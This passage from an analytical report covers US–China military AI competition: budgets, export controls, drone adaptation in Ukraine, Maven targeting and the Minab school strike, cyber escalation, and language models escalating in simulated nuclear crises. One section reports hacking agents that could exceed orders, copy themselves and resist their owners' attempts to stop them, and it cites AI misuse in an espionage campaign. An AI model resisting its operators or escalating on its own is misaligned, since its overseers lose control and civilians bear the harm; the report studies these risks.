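| January 2022 to September 2023 | 1.7 | $675 million | $400 million |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 2.5 | $7.2 billion | $2.9 billion |

The yearly average rose about sevenfold between the last two periods, whose midpoints are roughly two years apart. The latest contracts could be worth at most $91.8 billion if every option were used, almost 99 percent of it for the Defense Department.

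This is very rapid growth, but Wallace's thresholds apply to a state's whole military budget, and an average of $2.9 billion a year is about 0.3 percent of a budget close to $1 trillion. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" is also a crude way to measure spending, because it misses AI inside larger weapons programs and includes older software relabeled as AI. Scharre's figure of $5 billion for one year is a hundred times the yearly average from the Brookings method for the same period. The growth within each series may be informative, but the totals are not reliable. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition".

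The Pentagon's budget requests for autonomous systems are much larger. For fiscal year 2026, the first year it gave autonomy its own category, it asked for $13.4 billion. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, $9.4 billion of this was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft, some of which have a human pilot on the ground.

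The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones, autonomy and related logistics for fiscal year 2027, and another $21 billion for counter-drone weapons (DefenseScoop, 2026). The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would grow about 240-fold, from $225.9 million. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all of the department's unmanned programs for the first time, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase is an accounting change. Compared with the previous year's $13.4 billion, the increase is at most fourfold. Most of the money depends on a special budget bill separate from the annual defense appropriation (Breaking Defense, 2026).

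The full 2027 request is $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That increase would easily exceed Wallace's threshold. Without the $350 billion that depends on the special bill, the increase would be about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation, just under the threshold.

Wallace's definition, however, requires spending growth to speed up on both sides at the same time, and China's announced defense budget grew by 7.2 percent each year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. That is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. China probably spends more than it announces, but the unannounced spending changes the growth rate only if it grows at a different pace from the announced budget.

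AI also explains little of the American increase, since autonomy and drones account for at most $40 billion of a rise of about $440 billion. China is not the only reason for the drone spending. The Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) connects the request with the drones and air defenses that American forces used in the war with Iran.

Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds with the new figures, at least by Wallace's definition, but that definition suits battleships better than AI. A navy trying to outbuild its rival had to pay for every ship, so its budget was a good measure of how hard it was competing. Two armies that license commercial models could compete intensely in AI while spending very little on it. Scharre responds to this point that counting private investment would raise the totals but make them an even less direct measure of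 arms spending.

The dispute is partly about the term "arms race", which implies abnormal spending. An action-reaction cycle doesn't require that, since two armies with fixed budgets can respond to each other by moving money from tanks to drones. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is more accurate. He worries that each side will automate more of its operations just to keep up with the other's speed, and he compares this with the way predators and prey evolve in response to each other.

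### How much of the pace is commercial?

A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that profit drives innovation in AI. The leading companies are not building weapons, and the best measures of their success are revenue and market share. On this view, generals in Washington and Beijing are mostly customers trying to keep up with the technology industry.

Much of the evidence is consistent with both militaries reacting to commercial AI. Hegseth credits commercial innovation with fueling the race, and his 30-day target is tied to companies' model releases. The PLA has asked suppliers for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to benefit from China's large markets for self-driving cars and civilian drones. If a company releases a better model, both militaries can start using something like it within months, and their programs will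 seem to move together even if neither is reacting to the other.

Some of what looks like commercial growth, though, has government support because of the rivalry between the two countries. Beijing offers subsidies and tax breaks to firms that adapt their products for defense, according to Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul. The Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" official policy.

Commercial motives also explain the pace of military AI better than its direction. Consumers have no use for software that identifies American submarines by sound, and few companies would buy a thousand expendable attack drones. Militaries choose these projects with an opponent in mind, even when the underlying models were developed for commercial customers.

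### Chips, minerals and models

The clearest sequence of reactions is in trade. Warnings that China was winning the AI race were common in Washington by 2022. According to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, these warnings helped motivate the Biden administration to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Yet Chinese military writers of the same period described their own side as "relatively lagging behind".

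On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. It argued that China's armed forces used such technology to make faster decisions and develop autonomous systems. The United States was responding to Chinese military AI, or at least to the prospect of it. A year later the department extended the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the original limits.

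China responded to US chip restrictions by restricting exports of materials. In July 2023, nine months after Washington imposed the restrictions, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics, would need licenses. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. Its government cited national security and denied that it was targeting any particular country. On December 2, 2024, Washington tightened the chip rules again, and the next day Beijing banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony, which is used in ammunition.

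In 2025 the dispute spread to rare earths, a group of metals needed for the magnets in motors and missiles. China restricted exports of seven of them in April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In late September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, including case-by-case reviews of exports for AI with military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, both governments suspended their newest measures for a year.

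This sequence meets all the tests for a reaction. The steps follow closely on each other, Beijing named the United States in its 2024 ban, the measures only make sense against a rival that needs the goods, and both sides eased their measures together. However, the governments were mostly reacting to each other's trade policies. Tariffs influenced the 2025 steps as much as anything the PLA or the Pentagon did with AI. The public evidence for an action-reaction cycle is stronger for the supply of AI than for its military use.

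The PLA's procurement documents, which include requests for chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, have since become part of the American debate. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss bills to tighten restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and other AI technology, and McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, presented the documents as evidence for such limits. The PLA's requests therefore gave American lawmakers a reason to withhold the chips, whether or not such controls slow the PLA down.

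On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers companies that install restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thinks China may be moving away from its long support for open-weight models.

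The draft probably has more to do with China's own interests than with retaliation, although it came four months after the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models for two weeks. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, and China has reason to keep valuable technology at home now that its companies have some. The draft's exemptions also leave Americans free to use most Chinese AI. If Beijing had mainly wanted to hurt the United States, it would more likely have withheld something that American companies can't easily replace, as it did with gallium.

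## How fast do opponents adapt to each other's AI in war?

Armies at war quickly learn how the enemy's military AI performs, because they can take apart crashed drones and see within days whether their own defenses still work. The United States and China, which are not fighting each other, can only guess how each other's military AI would perform in battle. An army at war that fails to respond loses soldiers, so reactions tend to come sooner than in peacetime procurement and are easier to trace to a cause.

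The most detailed public record of opponents adapting to each other's AI comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes the war as now defined less by territorial gains than by the two sides' efforts to out-innovate each other.

### From cheap drones to fiber-optic cable

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Most were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often straight into a target.

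An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, which a jammer can drown out with noise on the same frequencies. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* dates the build-up of jamming and air defenses on both sides to 2022 and 2023. Losses became so heavy that crews measured a drone's lifespan by the number of flights it made.

In 2024 Russian forces began flying FPV drones controlled through a thin fiber-optic cable that unrolls behind them, instead of by radio, which can be jammed. Russia was the first to do this, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian specialist who expected the cable to give one Russian model a shorter range and a smaller warhead. An army would hardly accept that unless it expected the enemy to jam its drones, so the switch to cable was almost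 certainly a reaction to jamming.

Ukraine copied Russia's cable-guided drones and also looked for ways to counter them. Ukrainian forces hung nets along main roads in the Donetsk region, where Russian drones were cutting off supplies. The Atlantic Council lists other countermeasures, including shotguns, acoustic sensors and experimental AI-assisted detection. Russia meanwhile extended the range of its cable-guided drones, reportedly to 50 or even 65 kilometers, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

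The other answer to jamming was to put AI software on the drone that recognizes the target and steers the last stretch after the radio link fails. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers for this purpose. Investigators had described these computers by December 2023. A computer found in the wreckage shows that the drone could run recognition software, but not how often the software picked the right target.

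Camouflage can hide soldiers from software as well as from people. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". But camouflage, like decoys, is older than AI, so its use is poor evidence that opponents are reacting to AI.

### Interceptor drones and the Russian response

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone that explodes on impact. On a typical night, it launches 100 to 200 of them. Ukraine couldn't get enough Western air-defense missiles to stop them, and each missile cost many times as much as the drone it destroyed.

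In July 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a production target for interceptors, cheap drones that chase and destroy other drones. By January 7, 2026, Ukraine was making them in large numbers, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* (2026) reports that by May Ukraine had noticed Russia using jamming, which started as a defense against drones, to protect its own attack drones. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defense minister, said that some Shaheds now carried a jammer at the rear to disrupt the interceptors behind them, though he wouldn't call it a "super innovation".

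By August, Russia was sending more Shahed-type drones with jet engines, which make them harder to intercept. Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* describes a search for interceptors that could keep up. Each side had changed its equipment in response to the other, and Ukraine had to do so again, so this sequence closely fits the definition of an action-reaction cycle.

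### How long an adaptation takes

The most widely quoted estimates come from Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the American think tank CNA, and the war correspondent David Kirichenko. According to CEPA, Bendett estimated that the two sides in the war were developing new drones and new defenses on a cycle of two weeks to three months. Kirichenko estimated that the cycle usually took a few months and sometimes a few weeks.

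These are informed estimates, and nobody seems to have timed a representative sample of adaptations. The range is wide partly because "cycle" covers very different tasks. A crew can switch a drone to a new radio frequency in an afternoon, but a new airframe needs a design, parts and a factory.

The official dates for interceptors give a longer figure. Ukraine took about six months to get from the president's target to mass production, and about four months later a Ukrainian official publicly described Russia's jammers. Both intervals are rough, because Ukraine had experimented with interceptors before July 2025 and armies seldom announce an enemy's new device as soon as they see it. Both governments also have reasons to exaggerate their speed, and the press may never report failed adaptations.

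According to an article published by LSE IDEAS (2026), victory goes to the side that innovates faster than its enemy adapts. If an army introduces a new drone every three months and the enemy needs one month to counter each one, the army has an advantage a third of the time. If the enemy needs three months, the army always has an advantage. The article also uses this reasoning to justify Ukraine's separate branch for unmanned systems.

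Speed is an incomplete measure of adaptation, because an army also has to produce what it invents. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* finds signs that Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but deploys proven designs in volume. Fielding 100,000 drones that work for one month may do more damage than fielding 1,000 that work for three.

### How much of this was AI?

Onboard target recognition was the only main step in this sequence that depended on AI. Cable, nets, radio jammers and jet engines are hardware, and the interceptors mattered largely because they were cheap and numerous. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that human pilots still fly most drones in the war remotely. An earlier report by CNAS, an American think tank, said drones had brought neither side a decisive advantage partly because much of the technology is commercial, so each side could quickly copy the other.

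A shortage of skilled people can also slow adaptation. Russia had invented a way around jamming, but a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv observed that the Russians opposite it still relied mostly on radio-controlled drones, which Ukraine could jam, because they lacked trained operators. AI might eventually ease this shortage, since a drone that guides itself through the last stretch of its flight requires less skill from its pilot.

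AI has played a larger role in sorting information. Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone video for vehicles and equipment, and Kempkey and colleagues cite an official figure from September 2024 of 12,000 Russian targets flagged a week, or more than one a minute. But someone still had to check each detection, find a weapon within reach and hit the target before it moved.

### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

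The American equivalent is much larger. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Palantir built on that work to create the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that sorts information and proposes targets or courses of action to a human commander. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. An officer can select a target, compare the aircraft and missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen. Language models summarize documents and look for patterns, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly still did this during the war on Iran.

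On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't name an earlier campaign for comparison.

A gain of that size is plausible for the staff work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If a target file took 100 hours and software cut the 97 hours of collecting to 7, the file would take 10 hours, with analysis still taking 3. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched a famous targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using about 20 people where that cell had used more than 2,000.

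But faster staff work alone doesn't enable a military to strike 1,000 targets. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) lists B-2 bombers, several types of fighter, carrier aircraft and attack drones. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against this set of targets. Much of the target list therefore existed before the war.

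Later totals fit that explanation. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 11,000 targets for the first 29 days.

The table combines this total with the first-day figure and the White House's total for the first 38 days, both from *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). All three are minimum figures, so the averages are approximate.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
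|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 29 days | 10,000 | 360 |
| Next 9 days | 2,000 | 220 |

The pace fell by nearly two thirds after the first day, as expected if American forces began with a prepared target list. Maven may have helped them sustain the later pace, since Klare describes it reviewing damage reports and producing new target lists within minutes. The totals don't show Maven's effect separately from the effects of shrinking weapon stocks and fewer remaining targets.

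Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since its tests in that period.

The war with Iran provides little evidence of how quickly an opponent adapts to AI targeting. Iran retaliated almost at once, but it was responding to the bombing and would have had the same reason to retaliate if the Americans had chosen every target without AI.

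### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, recorded at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission reported the same numbers, attributed the strike to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

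The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and American records still showed it as part of one. Accounts agree on this but differ on what AI contributed.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from human error rather than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, came to the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. On this account, the site was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts missed a new wall and a separate entrance in satellite images, and either missed or failed to record public information about the school.

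Bloomberg's later investigation, which EconoTimes summarizes, attributes a larger role to Maven. People involved in the military's internal review said Maven used the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, never assessed the site.

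The Decoder adds that an analyst noted in 2019 that the site was a school, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their computer systems weren't connected.

These accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go out of date, and Maven may then have passed on the mistake, made it look authoritative, and left less time to catch it. Suppose 10 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers with an hour for each entry might catch nine of them, while reviewers with a few minutes might catch five. Four more errors would then lead to strikes, even though the software caused none of the original errors.

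It is unknown whether a slower process would have saved this school. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, but the Pentagon had not published its investigation by October 23. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is compatible with every account above, because a person can approve a bad recommendation.

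Some targeting experts concluded that the military needs more AI, which could compare military records with public maps and flag a school for human review. But there is little evidence that AI spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied early American use of AI in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced harm.

### The request for more Tomahawks

After the war depleted its stocks, the US Navy asked for a 1,200 percent increase in production of Tomahawk cruise missiles, to 13 times the previous level, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*.

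The article argues that systems like Maven could drive such demand. A staff that finds targets faster uses up missiles faster, and a longer target list is of little use without enough weapons to strike the targets. Rivals that expect to face such a campaign may then buy more launchers and air defenses. This is plausible, but as the article acknowledges, no evidence ties the Tomahawk request to AI targeting. A navy would need to replace the missiles it fired even if its staff had chosen the targets by hand.

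### How the lessons spread

Countries outside a war can learn from it without suffering its losses. Kempkey and colleagues describe a community of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that trades battlefield lessons, develops weapons together and helps its members evade sanctions. By one estimate, China supplies four fifths of the critical electronic parts in Russia's drones. North Korea has promised up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. Iran's designs are tested in Ukraine, and Iran applies the results to weapons it later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

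The United States modeled its LUCAS attack drone on the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia had already used against Ukraine. American forces first used LUCAS in combat on the opening day of the war on Iran.

Kempkey and colleagues mostly document transfers of parts, workers and airframes. They say that human skill, not knowledge of AI, is what has spread from war zones to armed groups so far. This could change quickly, because copying a trained model costs almost nothing. But a model trained to recognize vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do badly at sea or in a desert, so the training data may be worth more than the model. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI, stating that it aimed to make drones more autonomous in its competition with Russia.

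Observers can also wrongly credit a war with lessons that others learned on their own. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. Most of that growth came long before 2025, when reports first emerged that people linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones.

Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that wars like Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, and they concede that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular battlefield.

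Governments also differ in how quickly they put a lesson to use. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) finds that Western powers have been slower to recognize that they are competing to adapt, and that time passes between identifying a problem, finding a solution and getting it to the troops. It recommends that American leaders take more risks with innovation to shorten that delay. In Ukraine, where estimates of how long adaptation takes range from weeks to months, a solution that arrives a year late may counter a weapon the enemy has already replaced.

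## Can steady low-level use lead to war or catastrophe?

Most of what states do to each other with AI happens outside wars, especially in hacking. Hacking has so far been very safe for the states that do it. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who usually side with the pessimists, accepted in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that no state had ever responded to another state's cyber attack with military force.

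The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes a dataset of 433 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Espionage made up 61 percent of them, and the more serious attacks, which degraded the target's systems, made up about 11 percent. No operation was rated above 6 on a ten-point severity scale, where 10 means massive loss of life.

### Why hacking has rarely led to fighting

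In 1965, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder offered an explanation that scholars call the stability-instability paradox. If two rivals both have nuclear weapons, each is so afraid of a major war that it won't start one or let a small conflict grow into one. Both know this, so they feel free to start small conflicts. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but they backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Angola. In the same way, a state can hack a nuclear-armed rival's foreign ministry without much fear of an air raid in return.

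The statistical evidence for the paradox is mixed. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to fight a war but more likely to have smaller clashes. In 2015 Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller used different methods and found neither effect. Few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and those pairs have hardly ever fought, so the results depend heavily on the choice of method.

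The paradox also allows for conflicts much larger than a hack. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) compares today's rivalry with the Cold War and concludes that limited conventional fighting is more likely in the seas around East Asia now than a ground war was in Europe then. It also concludes that such fighting might lead to a limited nuclear war.

*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) attributes the lack of escalation to the nature of cyber tools. A government that wants to retaliate hard may lack access to the right network when it needs it, since getting into a power grid or a military command system takes long preparation. The effects are also hard to predict, because malicious software often works on only one kind of machine. Stuxnet reached computers around the world but physically damaged only the Iranian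 centrifuges it was built for. Using a tool may reveal it, so a government has to weigh retaliation against losing its access. Bombing a country over a hack also usually seems disproportionate.

Borghard and Lonergan know of two cases in which a state responded to hacking with force: American drone strikes against the Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both responses targeted non-state groups, and neither widened the conflict.

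AI could remove some of this protection, because agents that write exploits on demand would give a government more ways to retaliate during a crisis. Bombing in response to cyberattacks would still seem disproportionate, but only as long as the attacks did little lasting harm.

Hacking may sometimes replace fighting. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems. Iran did not respond violently, and Healey and Jervis call this effect a pressure release. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research center, objects that claims about cyber operations calming military crises are extrapolations from studies not designed to test them.

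### How volume changes the risk

A few hundred operations without a war are weak evidence about what thousands of operations a year would bring. If each operation has a chance p of crossing the threshold of armed conflict, and a state carries out n of them in a year, the chance that at least one crosses it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to an invented risk of 1 in 10,000 per operation, and to half that risk.

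| Operations per year | Yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 | Yearly risk at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 22% |

A state that went from 100 operations a year to 5,000 would have to cut the risk per operation to 1 in 500,000 to keep the yearly risk at 1 percent. Growth on this scale is plausible because an AI agent can work for hours while needing only a few minutes of its operator's time, as Claude did in the Chinese espionage campaign.

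Nobody knows the risk per operation, and past operations are not enough to determine it. If each of the 433 operations in the dataset had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, there would still have been a 65 percent chance that none did. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been 96 percent. States have carried out many more operations than the dataset contains, which makes the lower figure more likely. But victims never noticed some of those operations, so those couldn't have provoked anyone.

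The formula also assumes that operations are independent, so one operation's outcome doesn't change the odds for the next. But victims may get used to repeated intrusions, or lose patience with them. Thousands of agents that run on the same model also share its flaws, and one bad update could make all of them act recklessly at the same time.

The political situation also affects all operations at the same time. Suppose nine years in ten are calm and carry no risk, while in the tenth a crisis raises the risk to 1 in 1,000 per operation. The average risk per operation is still 1 in 10,000. With 5,000 operations a year, the average yearly risk is about 10 percent instead of 39 percent, but in the crisis year it is over 99 percent. A government could not estimate the risk in the crisis year from its experience in the nine calm years.

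Healey and Jervis think that real rivalries are somewhat like this. In calm times, leaders see hacking as a mild option. In an acute crisis, a government that expects war anyway may want to attack early, because cyber weapons work best when the target is not expecting them. Healey and Jervis call this reversal the escalation inversion. They also worry that hacking could cause such a crisis, since states now routinely carry out operations that they would have considered risky 20 years earlier. The main American military cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018.

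Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder asked whether disturbances between rivals in constant contact die down or reinforce themselves. The answer may differ between calm times and crises. According to War on the Rocks, those who worry about escalation and those who doubt it are both partly right.

### Intrusions near nuclear weapons

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines whether a government might respond with force if it discovered a cyber intruder during a crisis between the United States and China and couldn't tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack. It notes that scholars disagree, and that some have found little evidence that hacking affects relations between states in this way.

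The danger is greatest in networks that serve nuclear forces. Some satellites support both conventional and nuclear operations. An intruder might want only the data such a satellite sends the army about a convoy, but the victim would find a foreign government inside a system it relies on to control or warn its nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical AI system with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. The side that lost them might think its rival was attacking its nuclear forces, even though neither side had connected AI to a nuclear weapon.

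Kraprayoon and Ee, writing in Just Security, say that operations have not escalated seriously so far partly because human operators calibrate them and can pause or abort them. They worry that autonomous agents will attack military systems more often and fail in ways that people understand less well, though they don't expect agents to make states want escalation. If an operation spread into a nuclear command system by mistake, a crisis might begin before anyone could explain what had happened.

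An intrusion could also coincide with a false alarm. Kempkey and colleagues cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems from 1977 to 1984, almost three a week. If alarms still came at that rate, a government that found an intruder in its warning network would have about a 94 percent chance of a false alarm within the next week. Its officers would normally check the alarm and dismiss it, but with an intruder in the network, they would have reason to distrust the equipment they used to check.

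### Agents that exceed their orders

A design flaw, enemy tampering, or an unexpected interaction between several agents might cause an agent to do something nobody ordered. Kraprayoon and Ee point out that military hacking agents would be especially hard to stop. Their makers would build them to survive defenders' attempts to remove them, and the same abilities could help them resist their owners. An agent that could copy itself would also make the volume calculation unreliable, because its owners would no longer decide how many operations took place.

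War gives governments a reason to deploy such systems before they have tested them properly. Kempkey and colleagues consider this plausible but highly conditional. Haste increases the danger only if safety measures greatly reduce a military's speed or capability, and commanders also want weapons that behave predictably. They call loss of control the most speculative of the dangers they examine, and don't try to quantify it.

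Governments have taken this kind of shortcut with nuclear weapons. Kempkey and colleagues cite political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that the US Air Force compromised its safeguards when it rushed Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base. Only one launch control center was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without authority. No unauthorized launch occurred, but the Air Force had accepted a risk it would normally have ruled out.

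### Shorter decision time

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition will automate more of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. They fear that a state might eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating launch decisions, is a precedent. A weaker state losing ground might find such a system attractive.

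Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds no serious proposal to give up that control, but considers the promises incomplete. Software could process the sensor data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response. A president who then gave the order would technically be in control, but would know only what the software had reported. People also tend to defer to computers, as some American officers reportedly did with Maven's target list in Iran.

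An incident in November 1979 shows why outside knowledge matters. Somebody loaded a training tape into an American nuclear command computer, which then displayed a realistic Soviet attack. People recognized the mistake. An AI system that relied on the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a good training tape contains the same data a real one would produce.

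AI could also give leaders more time to think by resolving conflicting signals faster, but a government that planned to launch its missiles before they could be destroyed would still be in a hurry. Fears about hidden nuclear forces could push more governments towards such plans.

### Regional wars that draw in great powers

A regional war could also draw the great powers into fighting each other. Kempkey and colleagues break this path into steps: great powers have to join opposite sides, their involvement has to create pressure to escalate, and diplomacy has to fail.

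Suppose great powers take opposite sides in one regional war in five, and one in ten of those wars creates serious pressure to escalate. If diplomats defuse 99 percent of these crises, a regional war has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a great-power war. If they defuse only 95 percent, the chance is 1 in 1,000. This small loss of diplomatic skill would be almost impossible to observe in advance, yet it makes escalation to a great-power war five times as likely.

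Dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts produced no war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to their argument, but they attribute the absence of war to successful management of a high risk. The superpowers had well-practiced channels of communication, recognized each other's nuclear red lines and usually had hours to decide. Deterrence often failed at lower levels. Adversaries escalated in 41 percent of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally.

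The Cold War record is also less reassuring than the absence of a declared war between the superpowers suggests. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones there. The superpowers avoided a declared war partly because both kept quiet about these air battles. Commercial satellites and cheap translation would make such a secret much harder to keep today.

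Kempkey and colleagues identify several places where great powers could now come into conflict. Chinese pressure on Philippine ships in the South China Sea could trigger an American treaty obligation. India and Pakistan have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. In Sudan, at least six outside states support the warring sides. Hiim and Tunsjø add Taiwan. They argue in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War* that a conflict there would encourage escalation in ways that tensions in Europe never did.

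AI could make these situations worse if an autonomous weapon hit a great power's forces by mistake, or if forged recordings spread while diplomats were trying to calm a crisis. But it could also improve early warning. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that AI is somewhat likely to make regional wars more dangerous in this way, though perhaps only slightly.

### What language models do in simulated crises

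In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries and found that most of them escalated. Some got into arms races, and a few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones have behaved in some of the same ways.

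In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against each other. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to concessions. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Deadlines also changed the results, with GPT-5.2 winning none of its games without a deadline but 75 percent of those with one. If leaders relied on advice from such models, having less time to decide might change the advice as well as how carefully they could read it.

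In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed lists of options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose a strike most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to avoid escalation altogether.

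This is far from Payne's result that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, partly because he counted whole games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 decisions, so if each decision had a 2 percent chance of being a strike, almost half of the games would include one. The scenarios probably explain the rest of the gap, since Payne's crises built up over many turns against an opponent that also escalated.

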